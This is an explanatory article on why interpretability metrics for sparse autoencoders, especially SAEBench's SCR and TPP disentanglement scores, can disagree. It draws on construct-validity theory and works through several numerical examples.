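# When interpretability metrics that claim to measure the same property disagree

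## What interpretability metrics score, and when a metric is valid

Interpretability research studies what a neural network has learned and why it behaves as it does, by examining its internal workings as well as its output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the field from the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that networks can spread a concept over many units, to methods that by mid-2024 could extract features from models with billions of parameters. As methods multiplied, researchers came to compare them using metrics, which are procedures that score a method on some property. These properties include disentanglement, the separation of distinct concepts into distinct parts of a description, and faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what produced the model's output.

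Two metrics for the same property can rank the same models in opposite orders. In *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, Baker and Li (2025) compared two sparse autoencoders, which are tools for breaking a model's internal activity into simpler pieces. They used two metrics from *SAEBench*, a widely used test suite by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) that lists both under "feature disentanglement". The newer design scored better than the older one on one metric and worse on the other. Baker and Li note that someone reporting only one metric could have confidently claimed that either design was better, depending on the metric chosen.

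### Activations, latents and circuits

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. The one-layer model in most of Baker and Li's experiments has 512 activations per token, which can be pictured as a point in a 512-dimensional space. Much interpretability research assumes that concepts correspond to directions in that space. If there is a direction for "this text is in French", activations on French text lie further along it than activations on English text.

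Such a direction is fairly easy to find with labelled examples. A researcher can collect activations from biographies of professors and nurses, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the two using only the activations. High accuracy shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, and Barez and colleagues advise care about the conclusions that presence alone can support.

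A sparse autoencoder (SAE) yields directions without labels. It is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and each entry in the dictionary is a latent. In the basic design that Karvonen and colleagues describe, an encoder converts the activation x into a list of latent strengths h, and a decoder converts the strengths back into an approximation x̂:

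h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

The SAE learns the matrices W and the offsets b. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most latents can stay off for any given token. Each column of W_D is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction. Training reduces ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁, the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the active latents. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two terms.

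The penalty favours reconstructions whose latent strengths have a smaller total. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (3, 4). A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuilds it from two latents, at strengths 3 and 4. A dictionary that also contains (0.6, 0.8) can rebuild it from one latent at strength 5. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the penalty applies to a total of 7 for the first and 5 for the second, so training pushes towards the single latent. Researchers hope that latents found this way match concepts a person would recognise, such as "this token starts with S".

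To learn what a latent does, researchers often ablate it by replacing its activity with zero, an average or a value from another input, and see what changes. If zeroing three latents ruins a probe for gender while a probe for profession still works, those latents probably carry information about gender. Researchers also use ablation to test a circuit, a subset of a model's components and connections proposed as the mechanism of one behaviour. One well-known circuit is for completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Position* (2026), a paper about causal claims in interpretability, notes that patching, which swaps in activity from another input, can have a measurable effect through a dormant or parallel pathway. In that case, the effect does not show that the proposed circuit is the whole mechanism.

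### The property and the score

Researchers can't observe disentanglement directly. Psychologists faced the same problem with anxiety and intelligence, and AI researchers still borrow the approach that Cronbach and Meehl developed for it. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines a construct as an attribute that a researcher postulates and assumes is reflected in test performance. Anxiety is a construct, while the sweat on a student's palms after the student learns of a failed exam is measurable. Similarly, disentanglement is a construct, and the drop in a probe's accuracy after someone zeroes twenty latents is a score. Researchers need separate evidence that the score measures disentanglement.

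The evidence has to cover both reliability and construct validity. Reliability is the degree to which a metric gives the same score when a researcher measures the same object again. Construct validity is the degree to which the score reflects the construct it is named after, and a reliable metric can lack it.

A researcher might score disentanglement by the average number of active latents per token, on the theory that a well-organised dictionary needs few of them. The calculation contains no randomness, so the same SAE on the same text always gets the same score. But the score measures sparsity, which an SAE can achieve without disentangling concepts. Karvonen and colleagues imagine an extreme case, an SAE with unlimited latents of which exactly one is active at a time. Such an SAE could store a separate latent for every activation, as in a lookup table. It would reconstruct every activation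 perfectly and get the best possible score, yet no concept would have its own latent. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, states the general rule that any arbitrary function of an SAE's latents will look dependable so long as it is repeatable.

### How a researcher can tell that a metric is valid

The simplest way to validate a metric is to compare it with a criterion, an independent measure that everyone accepts as the standard. If a school wants to replace dictation with a multiple-choice spelling test, it can give pupils both and compute the correlation, which measures the new test's criterion validity. Cronbach and Meehl recognized that this method doesn't work for constructs such as anxiety, because no single outcome is a fully adequate definition of them. A researcher who insists on a criterion will want a better one to check it against, and so on without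 end.

Cronbach and Meehl instead proposed spelling out what the theory of the construct predicts and testing many of those predictions. In an invented example, test X correlates at 0.50 with sweating after an exam failure. That alone could mean that X measures academic ambition. But X also correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. Anxiety explains this pattern much better than ambition does. They called the web of predictions a nomological network. They also wrote that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences", so a score that is good evidence for one claim may be useless for another.

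Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned part of this into a routine. Convergent validity requires that measures of one construct agree, and discriminant validity requires that they agree more with each other than with measures of different constructs. In a 1930s test of social intelligence, three subtests correlated with one another at only 0.23 to 0.31. When Campbell and Fiske paired each with a mental alertness subtest that used a similar kind of task, the correlations were 0.31 to 0.48. These results gave little evidence that social intelligence was a separate trait.

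Similar tasks alone can raise the correlation between two scores, because each score reflects both the property and the method used to measure it. Campbell and Fiske cite an animal experiment that measured hunger and thirst with an activity wheel. The two measurements correlated at 0.87, about as highly as each did with its own repetition. Hunger measured on the wheel correlated at only 0.48 with hunger measured in a different apparatus. They therefore placed reliability and validity on one scale, defining reliability as agreement between methods that are as similar as possible and validity as agreement between methods that are as different as possible.

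Baker and Li's two metrics both zero out latents and then use probes to measure the damage. This shared method could have explained agreement between the metrics, which makes their disagreement more surprising. Sparsity could also make metrics agree without measuring the same property, since Karvonen and colleagues report that many SAE metrics correlate strongly with it. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes a similar problem with tests of what language models can do. The main factor that standard statistical models extract from many tests appears to be largely a proxy for model size, even though pooling the tests should average out the faults of each.

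Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied these checks to AI tests in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a scoring rule. Benchmarks of the same safety concept often ranked the models differently. Benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and other capabilities often agreed as closely with benchmarks of different concepts as with benchmarks of the same concept. BBQ-accuracy, a score meant to measure social bias, agreed more closely with the reasoning benchmarks than with other tests of bias.

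Many benchmark developers publish no evidence that their benchmarks measure what they claim to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced language-model benchmarks. Of these articles, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, though the reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested. Some 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, and 35.2% compared the benchmark with others of similar phenomena. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages have limited reliability. On 46 articles that two experts read, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review covers tests of model abilities, not interpretability metrics. In the nearest equivalent for explanation methods, *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, Gipiškis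 and Kurasova (2026) examined eleven surveys of metrics for such methods and found that papers rarely acknowledge or interpret disagreements between the metrics.

### How to measure agreement between two rankings

Different metrics have different scales, so researchers usually compare how each metric ranks the same objects. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ. For n objects without ties, ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an object's two ranks. It is +1 when the two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With five SAEs, the denominator is 120. The table gives the ranks from one invented metric, M, and from three others to compare with it.

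| SAE | M | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Σd² against M | | 4 | 20 | 40 |
| ρ with M | | +0.8 | 0 | −1 |

Metric Q ranks B, C, D and E in the same order as M but moves A from first place to last, which is enough to make the correlation between the two metrics zero. This disagreement matters to a researcher who wants to pick the best SAE, but not to one who only wants to rank the other four.

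Small panels also produce high correlations by chance. Of the 120 possible orders of five objects, eight correlate with M at +0.8 or higher, so a metric that ranked at random would do as well as P one time in fifteen. With two objects, as in Baker and Li's comparison, ρ can only be +1 or −1, and a single reversed pair is little evidence of how two metrics relate in general.

### Three readings of a disagreement

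Cronbach and Meehl wrote that when two tests of one construct fail to correlate as expected, the correlation alone cannot show whether the fault lies in one test, the other or the construct. They also allowed that the experiment might not have tested the prediction properly. Likewise, when two interpretability metrics disagree, the fault may lie in the metrics, in the construct they claim to measure, or in the experiment that compared them.

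The disagreement may be noise. Most SAE metrics involve random choices, such as which latents to sample, and if two SAEs differ by less than those choices change the score, their order is close to random. Noise matters more when the SAEs are similar. If a metric's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, real differences make up 96% of the variance in observed scores among SAEs whose true scores have a standard deviation of 0.10, but only half among near-copies whose true scores have a standard deviation of 0.02. This share is the usual measure of reliability. If the errors of two metrics are independent, their expected correlation is at most the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Two metrics of exactly the same property, each with a reliability of one half, would therefore correlate at about 0.5. Averaging over more runs reduces this kind of disagreement.

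Metrics may also disagree because at least one of them is invalid. An invalid metric may give stable scores that track something other than the property it claims to measure, such as the number of latents in use. More runs would only estimate the wrong quantity more precisely. Researchers can detect the problem by testing the metric on cases where they know what the score should be. A metric fails such a test if a perfect solution does not get the highest score, or if a scrambled network scores as well as a trained one.

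The remaining possibility is that both metrics work but measure different constructs under one name. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, one psychologist uses "aggressiveness" to mean overt assault and another includes repressed hostility, so the same evidence can validate a test for one and refute it for the other. Karvonen and colleagues divide disentanglement into completeness, meaning that a small set of latents captures all of a concept, and isolation, meaning that different concepts use different latents. Suppose one SAE stores gender in a single latent that also carries profession, and another spreads gender over thirty latents that carry nothing else. The first SAE is better on completeness and the second on isolation, so two metrics that weighted these differently could rank the SAEs in opposite orders without either being wrong. Such cases are likely because the field uses terms inconsistently.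 In the surveys that Gipiškis and Kurasova examined, papers gave the same metric name to different definitions and different names to the same property.

This last reading is also the easiest to abuse, because it can be used to explain away any metric's bad results. Cronbach and Meehl allow a researcher to split a construct in two after a failed prediction, but require fresh data to test the new version. For two disentanglement metrics, that means showing that each one tracks its own narrower property in cases that did not suggest the split. More than one reading can be true at once, since a metric can be both noisy and invalid.

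### Why nobody can look up the right answer

Cronbach and Meehl use the history of temperature to show that a measure can start from a poor criterion and improve on it. The idea of temperature began with objects that feel hot or cold, and the first evidence for the mercury thermometer was that it roughly agreed with touch. The thermometer then proved more regular than touch, and the kinetic theory of gases eventually explained why. This process needs a theory that makes many testable predictions. When the theory is weak, a measure that doesn't fit it may be evidence against the theory rather than the measure, as *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) observes about measurement in economics.

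Interpretability is still near the start of this process. An SAE is meant to recover the features that a language model really uses, but as Chanin points out, nobody knows what those are. For the toy activation (3, 4), perfect reconstruction cannot show whether the model treats (0.6, 0.8) as one feature or as a mixture of two, and the sparsity penalty selects an answer without evidence from the model. Human labels help only in part. Karvonen and colleagues describe latents that respond to 95% of the tokens starting with S and miss an arbitrary 5%, and they count this as a defect. It clearly is one for a person who wants to read the dictionary, but the label doesn't show whether the model itself has a single unit for "starts with S".

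New SAE designs are accepted mostly because of small gains on these metrics, and Chanin warns that unreliable rankings lead researchers to put effort into changes that only look like improvements. Researchers can test a metric on an artificial model whose features they chose, because they can check the scores against those features. Failing this test is a reason to doubt the metric, but passing it doesn't show that the metric works on a real language model, where it may have biases that no one can measure without knowing the true features.

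## How the scores for sparse autoencoders are calculated

SAEBench contains eight metrics, because Karvonen and colleagues found no single ideal measure of SAE quality. They group the metrics by what a good SAE should do. Sparse probing and feature absorption measure whether individual latents represent known concepts. The autointerp score measures whether latents are easy to describe. Loss recovered measures whether the SAE's reconstructions preserve the language model's behaviour. Unlearning, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP) measure whether the SAE keeps separate concepts apart. SCR and TPP are the two metrics that disagreed in Baker and Li's comparison.

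Karvonen and colleagues applied the suite to more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. They trained these on activations from two language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. They wanted each SAE's evaluation to take at most one to two hours. SCR, TPP and sparse probing save time by using stored activations instead of rerunning the language model. They advise against combining the metrics into one number, since any choice of weights would be arbitrary.

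Loss recovered compares the language model's prediction error with its original activations (H_orig), with the SAE's reconstruction in their place (H*), and with zeros in their place (H₀). The score is (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀), so 1 means that the reconstruction leaves the error unchanged. Feature absorption measures gaps such as the missing 5% of tokens starting with S. Unlearning measures how far accuracy on hazardous biology questions falls when a researcher forces certain latents to negative values, provided that accuracy on unrelated questions stays above 99%. Chanin's audit of SAEBench leaves out absorption, because it diagnoses one specific defect, and unlearning, because it requires models trained for chat. The audit concentrates on the other metrics, which researchers use as general scores of quality.

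### SHIFT, the method behind SCR and TPP

SCR and TPP come from SHIFT, a method for correcting a biased classifier that Marks, Rager and colleagues introduced in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024). They trained a linear classifier on activations from Pythia-70M, a small language model, to tell professors from nurses in short biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so the classifier could use gender, profession or both. They then tested it on a set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. Its answers matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4%.

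Those two figures average about 75%, the maximum for any such classifier. In half of the balanced biographies, gender and profession are paired as they were in training, so an answer is right about both or wrong about both. In the other half, an answer is right about exactly one. A classifier that makes no mistakes on the matching half therefore averages 75%, and it can improve its profession accuracy only by using gender less.

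Marks and colleagues identified 67 latents that influenced the classifier and read text that activated each one. They judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, including some that promote words associated with women. Zeroing these 55 raised profession accuracy to 88.5% and lowered gender accuracy to 54.0%, close to chance. A classifier trained on the balanced data reached 93.0% profession accuracy. SHIFT is useful because it needs no labelled examples that separate gender from profession.

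In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) had to replace SHIFT's human editor to turn the method into a score for SAEs. One version used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as a judge to rate from 0 to 4 how closely each latent related to each concept. On 60 examples that the researchers labelled by hand, the judge's chance-corrected agreement with them was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. For a version without a judge, they trained a separate probe on gender labels and ablated the latents that had the most influence on it. Scores with and without the judge's filter correlated at 0.81. Karvonen and colleagues say they left the judge out of SAEBench because of its cost and possible biases.

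SHIFT depends on a person recognising the biased latents, whereas SCR replaces that person with gender labels. A high SCR score is therefore evidence that an SAE separates gender from profession, but not that a person could tell which latents are which by reading them. Marks and colleagues tried both kinds of selection, and the 55 latents chosen by people gave the same average accuracy, 88.5%, as 55 chosen using labels. But accuracy on the lowest-scoring of the four groups was 76.0% with the human selection and 62.9% with the label-based one. SCR uses average accuracy, so it would have given both selections the same score.

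### How to choose which latents to ablate

Both SCR and TPP rank latents by attribution, an estimate of how much each latent contributes to a probe's decisions. Karvonen and colleagues define it in their 2024 paper as:

attribution = (d · P) × (ā₊ − ā₋)

d is the latent's decoder direction and P is the list of the probe's weights. The dot product d · P multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results. The latent's average activation is ā₊ on examples of the concept and ā₋ on other examples.

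The formula works because the probe is linear. A latent with strength h adds h × (d · P) to the probe's score, regardless of the other latents. Attribution is therefore the latent's contribution to the gap between the probe's average scores for the two groups. Suppose a probe for "this person is a woman" has weights (1, 0.5) and a latent has the direction (0.6, 0.8). The dot product is 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. If the latent's average strength is 3 on women's biographies and 1 on men's, its attribution is (3 − 1) × 1 = 2. If the average is 3 on both, its attribution is zero, because it adds the same amount to both groups' average scores.

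A latent for the word "he" also gets a positive attribution from this probe. Its d · P is negative because it pushes the score down, and its difference in averages is negative because it is less active on women's biographies. Latents that push the probe towards wrong answers get negative attributions. SCR can select these latents because it ranks by the absolute value of the attribution. TPP keeps the sign and selects only from the top of the list. The two metrics can therefore ablate different latents for the same concept in the same SAE.

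After selecting N latents, the researcher sets them to zero and gives the result to the probe. SAEBench also adds back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so the ablation amounts to a subtraction:

x′ = x − (h₁d₁ + … + h_N d_N)

When no latents are ablated, the probe receives the original activation x, so a poor reconstruction alone can't lower the probe's accuracy. It also means that if an SAE captures only half of the gender signal, the other half stays in x′ even after the researcher ablates every gender latent.

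No theory determines how large N should be. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues increased N until the SAEs had significantly different scores, and they called the best choice of N an open problem. Those differences may not reflect the SAEs' quality. For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues calculated scores at values of N from 5 to 500 and mainly reported N = 20, which is few enough latents for a person to inspect. They found that comparisons between SAE designs gave similar results from N = 5 to N = 50, but not at N = 500. Chanin treats N = 10 as the standard setting. Scores at the same N may also not be comparable across SAEs. Baker and Li point out that SCR and TPP give higher scores for selective ablation, which is easier when an SAE has fewer latents in use.

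### Spurious correlation removal

To calculate SCR for professors and nurses, a researcher:

1. trains a probe on male professors and female nurses only
2. tests how well this biased probe identifies profession on the balanced set (A_base)
3. trains another probe on gender and uses it to rank the SAE's latents
4. ablates the top N latents and tests the biased probe again, without retraining it (A_ablated)
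5. tests a probe trained directly on profession, called the oracle (A_oracle).

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves:

SCR = (A_ablated − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

A score of 0 means no improvement, and 1 means the biased probe now matches the oracle. The score is negative if the ablation makes the probe worse at identifying profession. By this formula, the human editing in the original SHIFT experiment would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86.

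SAEBench uses eight pairs of classes. Four are pairs of professions with gender as the unwanted cue, and four are pairs of Amazon product categories with the reviewer's sentiment as the unwanted cue. Dividing by the possible improvement is meant to make scores comparable across these pairs, but it can greatly magnify small changes. Here are two invented pairs with the same gain in accuracy:

| | A_base | A_ablated | A_oracle | Gain | Possible gain | SCR |
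|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.1 |
| Pair 2 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.6 |

On a test set of 1,000 biographies, the ablation corrects a net 30 answers in each pair. An error of 0.01 in A_ablated would change the score by about 0.03 for pair 1 and by 0.2 for pair 2.

This does not affect how SAEs rank on a single pair. The biased probe and the oracle take the language model's activations as input, so every SAE trained on the same layer can share the same A_base and A_oracle. The ranking can change when scores are averaged over pairs, because an extra correct answer on pair 2 counts six times as much as one on pair 1. An SAE that does slightly better on pair 2 can therefore rank above one that does much better on pair 1.

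Pairs like the second one can pass the selection rule in the 2024 paper. Karvonen and colleagues chose pairs for which the biased probe was at least 60% accurate on both labels. Since the two accuracies average at most 75%, neither can exceed 90% under this rule, but the rule does not set a minimum for the possible gain.

The cue to remove can also differ between language models, so an SCR score depends partly on what the biased probe learned. In the 2024 experiments, probes on Pythia-70M relied mostly on gender, so the researchers ablated gender latents and measured profession accuracy. Probes on Gemma-2-2B relied mostly on profession. For professors and nurses, the biased probe's answers matched profession 86% of the time and gender 64%, which left little room to improve on profession. The researchers therefore ablated profession latents and measured gender accuracy, which rose to 83% with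 the best SAE. Training settings also affect what the probe learns. With a large batch size (the number of examples per training step), the Gemma-2-2B probe had less than 55% accuracy on gender.

### Targeted probe perturbation

SCR needs texts with two labels, such as profession and gender. Karvonen and colleagues designed TPP for the much more common datasets in which each text belongs to one of several classes. SAEBench uses five professions (accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker) and five Amazon product categories. For each class, the researcher trains a probe to distinguish that class from a random mix of the others, then selects the N latents with the highest attribution. The researcher then ablates one class's latents at a time and tests all five probes each time. In five of the 25 results, the ablated latents are those selected for the probe's own class, and in the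 other twenty they are those selected for a different class.

Let A_j be the accuracy of the probe for class j before any ablation, and A_ij its accuracy after the researcher ablates the latents for class i. The damage is A_j − A_ij, and:

TPP = average damage where i = j − average damage where i ≠ j

Suppose all five probes start at 0.95 accuracy. If ablating one class's latents lowers accuracy on average to 0.75 for that class's probe and to 0.92 for the other classes' probes, TPP is 0.20 − 0.03 = 0.17. The score is zero when the ablations have no effect or lower every probe's accuracy equally.

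TPP and SCR scores are on different scales because only SCR is a share of a possible maximum. If half of the test examples belong to the class, a probe with no useful information is right about half the time, so a probe that starts at 0.95 accuracy can lose about 0.45. That is roughly the highest possible TPP score. In Chanin's tests of one Gemma-2-2B SAE, TPP averaged only 0.025 at N = 10.

The 2024 paper by Karvonen and colleagues defines TPP using the maximum over classes in both terms, while SAEBench uses the mean. Both formulas, as printed, subtract the original accuracy from the accuracy after ablation. This would make a good SAE's score negative, although both papers treat higher scores as better. The definition above reverses the subtraction so that a drop in accuracy counts as positive.

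The choice between means and maxima can reverse the order of two SAEs. In this invented example with three classes, every ablation also reduces the accuracy of each other probe by 0.01:

| | Damage to each class's own probe | TPP with means | TPP with maxima |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE A | 0.20, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| SAE B | 0.12, 0.12, 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

SAE A isolates one class well and the other two hardly at all, so it does better only with maxima. Using means also reduces the penalty for overlap between classes. If ablating the accountant latents reduced the attorney probe's accuracy by 0.40, and this were the only unwanted drop, the second term would be 0.40 with maxima but 0.02 with means, because SAEBench averages over twenty results. A TPP score from 2024 and one from SAEBench may therefore measure different things.

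### How one set of latents can pass SCR and fail TPP

The two metrics can disagree about the same ablation. For example, suppose an activation contains two numbers, one for gender and one for profession, and an SAE reconstructs it perfectly. Women's biographies activate three latents with strengths of 4, 3 and 2, which bring the gender number to +9. Men's biographies activate three others with the same strengths, which bring it to −9. The latents for nurses have strengths of 3, 2 and 1 and bring the profession number to +6, and those for professors bring it to −6. The biased probe adds the two numbers and outputs "nurse" if the total is positive.

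With N = 2, the researcher ablates the strongest latent for women and the strongest latent for men. The gender number is then +5 or −5.

| Biography | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Female nurse | 9 + 6 = 15, nurse | 5 + 6 = 11, nurse |
| Male professor | −9 − 6 = −15, professor | −5 − 6 = −11, professor |
| Female professor | 9 − 6 = 3, nurse (wrong) | 5 − 6 = −1, professor |
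| Male nurse | −9 + 6 = −3, professor (wrong) | −5 + 6 = 1, nurse |

Accuracy rises from 0.5 to 1. The oracle's accuracy is also 1, so SCR is (1 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 1, a perfect score.

To calculate TPP for the same latents, we treat gender and profession as the two classes. SAEBench compares several professions, but the arithmetic is the same. The gender probe uses only the gender number, which is still positive for every woman and negative for every man after the ablation, so the probe still classifies everyone correctly. The profession probe is unaffected. Ablating the two strongest profession latents leaves the profession number at +3 or −3, and both probes again classify everyone correctly. All the damage terms are zero, so TPP is 0.

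The scores differ because the biased probe's output depends on whether the gender or profession signal is stronger, while the gender probe's output depends only on the gender signal. SCR becomes perfect once the gender signal falls below 6, because it is then weaker than the profession signal. TPP stays at zero until the gender signal is too weak to classify anyone by gender. In real data, signals vary from text to text, so a partial ablation would cause some errors and TPP would usually be low rather than exactly zero.

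An SAE that stored each gender and each profession in a single latent would score 1 on SCR and 0.5 on TPP at the same N. It would therefore score higher on TPP than the SAE with three latents for each, but the same on SCR. The SAE with three latents for each would also reach 0.5 on TPP if the researcher ablated all six of its latents for each concept.

Karvonen and colleagues prefer zeroing latents to other interventions because zeroing should remove a concept's influence only if the researcher has found all of the concept's latents. In this example, that reasoning holds for TPP but not for SCR, which gives a perfect score while more than half of the gender signal remains. Both calculations are correct, but SCR measures whether an ablation can change which of two signals dominates, while TPP measures whether it can remove a signal altogether.

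### Sparse probing

Sparse probing scores an SAE without ablating any latents. For each task, the researcher runs texts through the SAE's encoder and averages each latent's strength over the tokens in each text. They then select the k latents whose averages differ most between texts with the task's concept and texts without it, and train a probe on those k averages alone. The score is the probe's accuracy on new texts.

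SAEBench has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, which cover professions, product reviews, human languages, programming languages and news topics. Each task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts. Karvonen and colleagues tried probes that use k = 1, 2 and 5 latents and focused on k = 1, since a concept is easiest for a person to find when it has its own latent. Small details of the data can give a probe a shortcut, so in the programming tasks the researchers skipped the first 150 characters of each file to make the probe less likely to rely on licence notices.

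This score doesn't use the decoder, because the selection uses only the difference in average strength and the probe reads the strengths directly. High accuracy also doesn't require a latent to match a concept exactly. If a latent is active on 95% of tokens starting with S and on no others, a probe using it alone would be right 97.5% of the time on equal numbers of S and non-S tokens. The gap that Karvonen and colleagues count as a defect would therefore lower accuracy by only 2.5 points. A latent that is active too often may not lower the score at all, since, as Chanin notes, the probe can learn its own threshold for each latent. The score also doesn't fall if one latent serves two concepts, as long as it separates the texts in each task. Sparse probing therefore measures whether a few latents are enough to detect a concept, but largely doesn't measure isolation.

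A later version, sae-probes, has 113 tasks. It penalizes large probe weights and sets the strength of the penalty by cross-validation, which tests several values on held-out parts of the training data. Chanin writes that the larger set of tasks makes the results depend less on which datasets are included, and that cross-validation makes them less sensitive to probe settings. SAE Bench's current software page, *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, lists sae-probes separately from the original evaluation. The two can give different results for the same SAE at the same k, so a paper that reports "sparse probing" should specify which it used.

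### Autointerp scores

SCR, TPP and sparse probing apply only to concepts for which researchers have labels, so they cover a small fraction of an SAE's latents. Autointerp can score any latent that is ever active. One language model, the explainer, reads texts that activate the latent and writes a short description of what they have in common. A second model, the scorer, uses the description to predict where the latent will be active. Accurate predictions suggest that the description fits the latent and that the latent is simple enough to describe.

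van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compare four ways to turn this idea into a number:

- **Simulation.** The scorer predicts the latent's strength at each token. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths, from −1 to 1.
- **Detection.** The scorer sees whole passages and says which ones activate the latent.
- **Fuzzing.** The scorer sees passages with certain tokens marked and says whether the latent is really active on all of them.
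- **Purity.** The scorer rates how clearly each passage expresses the described concept, without knowing the latent's strength. The score is high if the passages that activate the latent most are the ones that express the concept.

These scores can differ for a single latent. Suppose a latent is active only on the word "plaintiff" and the explainer describes it as "text about court cases". The detection score will probably be high, because a passage with that word is usually about a court case and a random passage usually isn't. The simulation score will probably be low, because the description doesn't indicate which word in the passage matters. The fuzzing score should also be lower, because the scorer has no reason to reject a passage in which "judge" is wrongly marked. Purity falls if the sample includes passages about court cases that don't contain the word "plaintiff".

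Purity uses average precision, which is higher when relevant passages are nearer the top of a list. Suppose four passages, ranked from strongest to weakest activation, are relevant, relevant, irrelevant and relevant. The share of relevant passages so far is 1/1 at the first relevant passage, 2/2 at the second and 3/4 at the third, for an average of 0.92. If the irrelevant passage came first, the shares would be 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, and the average would fall to 0.64.

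SAEBench's autointerp score is similar to detection but is calculated differently. For each of 1,000 randomly chosen latents, the scorer is given fourteen passages. Ten are random, two are the passages that activate the latent most, and two come from a sample weighted towards stronger activation. The score is the fraction of passages for which the scorer correctly predicts whether the latent activates. If none of the random passages activates the latent, a scorer that always answers "no" is right about ten of the fourteen and scores 0.71.

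In contrast, van der Ben and colleagues use ten activating and ten random passages and report AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen activating passage gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen inactive one. If the scorer answers only "yes" or "no", AUC is the average of its accuracy on the two kinds of passage, so always answering "no" gives 0.5. A scorer that recognises half of the activating passages and rejects all the random ones gets 0.86 by SAEBench's method and 0.75 by AUC, so two papers can report quite different detection scores for equally good scorers.

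The prompts can also lead to differences. Van der Ben and colleagues describe simulation as a prediction for each token, but their printed prompt is for one number per text. They also describe fuzzing as hiding tokens, while the prompt marks them. Other possible sources of difference include the language models, the source and length of the passages, and the random sample of latents, which can change from run to run.

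### RAVEL

RAVEL measures whether changing some latents changes one fact in a language model's output and leaves related facts alone. For example, a researcher might try to make the model say that Paris is in Japan but that people there still speak French. The researcher encodes the model's activations for "Paris" and "Tokyo", uses a trained mask to select which latent values to copy from Tokyo to Paris, decodes the result and lets the model complete the sentence. The cause score measures how often the target fact changes as intended, the isolation score measures how often the other facts stay the same, and the disentanglement score is the average of the two. If an SAE reconstructed activations perfectly, copying nothing would give a cause score of 0, an isolation score of 1 and a disentanglement score of 0.5, so the average is hard to interpret without the other two scores. Karvonen and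 colleagues report 0.87 for a supervised method used as an upper reference point. They test facts about cities and Nobel laureates, and unlike in SCR and TPP, they don't add back the SAE's reconstruction error, because doing so often lowered the score by about 0.02. RAVEL's main advantage over SCR and TPP is that it tests the model's own output rather than that of a probe, which may use information that the model ignores.

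### What each score uses and rewards

Some scores use both an SAE's encoder and its decoder, while others use only the encoder. A researcher can change the settings in the last column without changing the SAE.

| Score | Part of the SAE | What it rewards | Free settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | Encoder and decoder | Weakening an unwanted cue enough for a biased probe to rely on the wanted one | N, class pairs, probe training, method of selecting latents |
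| TPP | Encoder and decoder | Damaging one class's probe while sparing the others | N, classes, probe training, means or maxima |
| Sparse probing | Encoder | Detecting a concept from k latents | k, datasets, averaging over tokens, probe training |
| sae-probes | Encoder | Detecting a concept from k latents, across 113 tasks | k, choice of accuracy, AUC or another measure |
| Simulation | Encoder | Descriptions that predict a latent's strength at each token | Language models, prompts, passages, sample of latents |
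| Detection | Encoder | Descriptions that predict which passages activate a latent | As for simulation, plus the share of activating passages and the choice of accuracy or AUC |
| Fuzzing | Encoder | Descriptions that identify the tokens on which a latent is active | As for simulation, plus how to choose wrongly marked tokens |
| Purity | Encoder | Strong activation only on passages that express the described concept | As for simulation, plus the rating scale |
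| RAVEL | Encoder and decoder | Changing one fact in the model's output while preserving others | Entities and facts, mask training, treatment of reconstruction error |

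## Several metrics applied to the same sparse autoencoders

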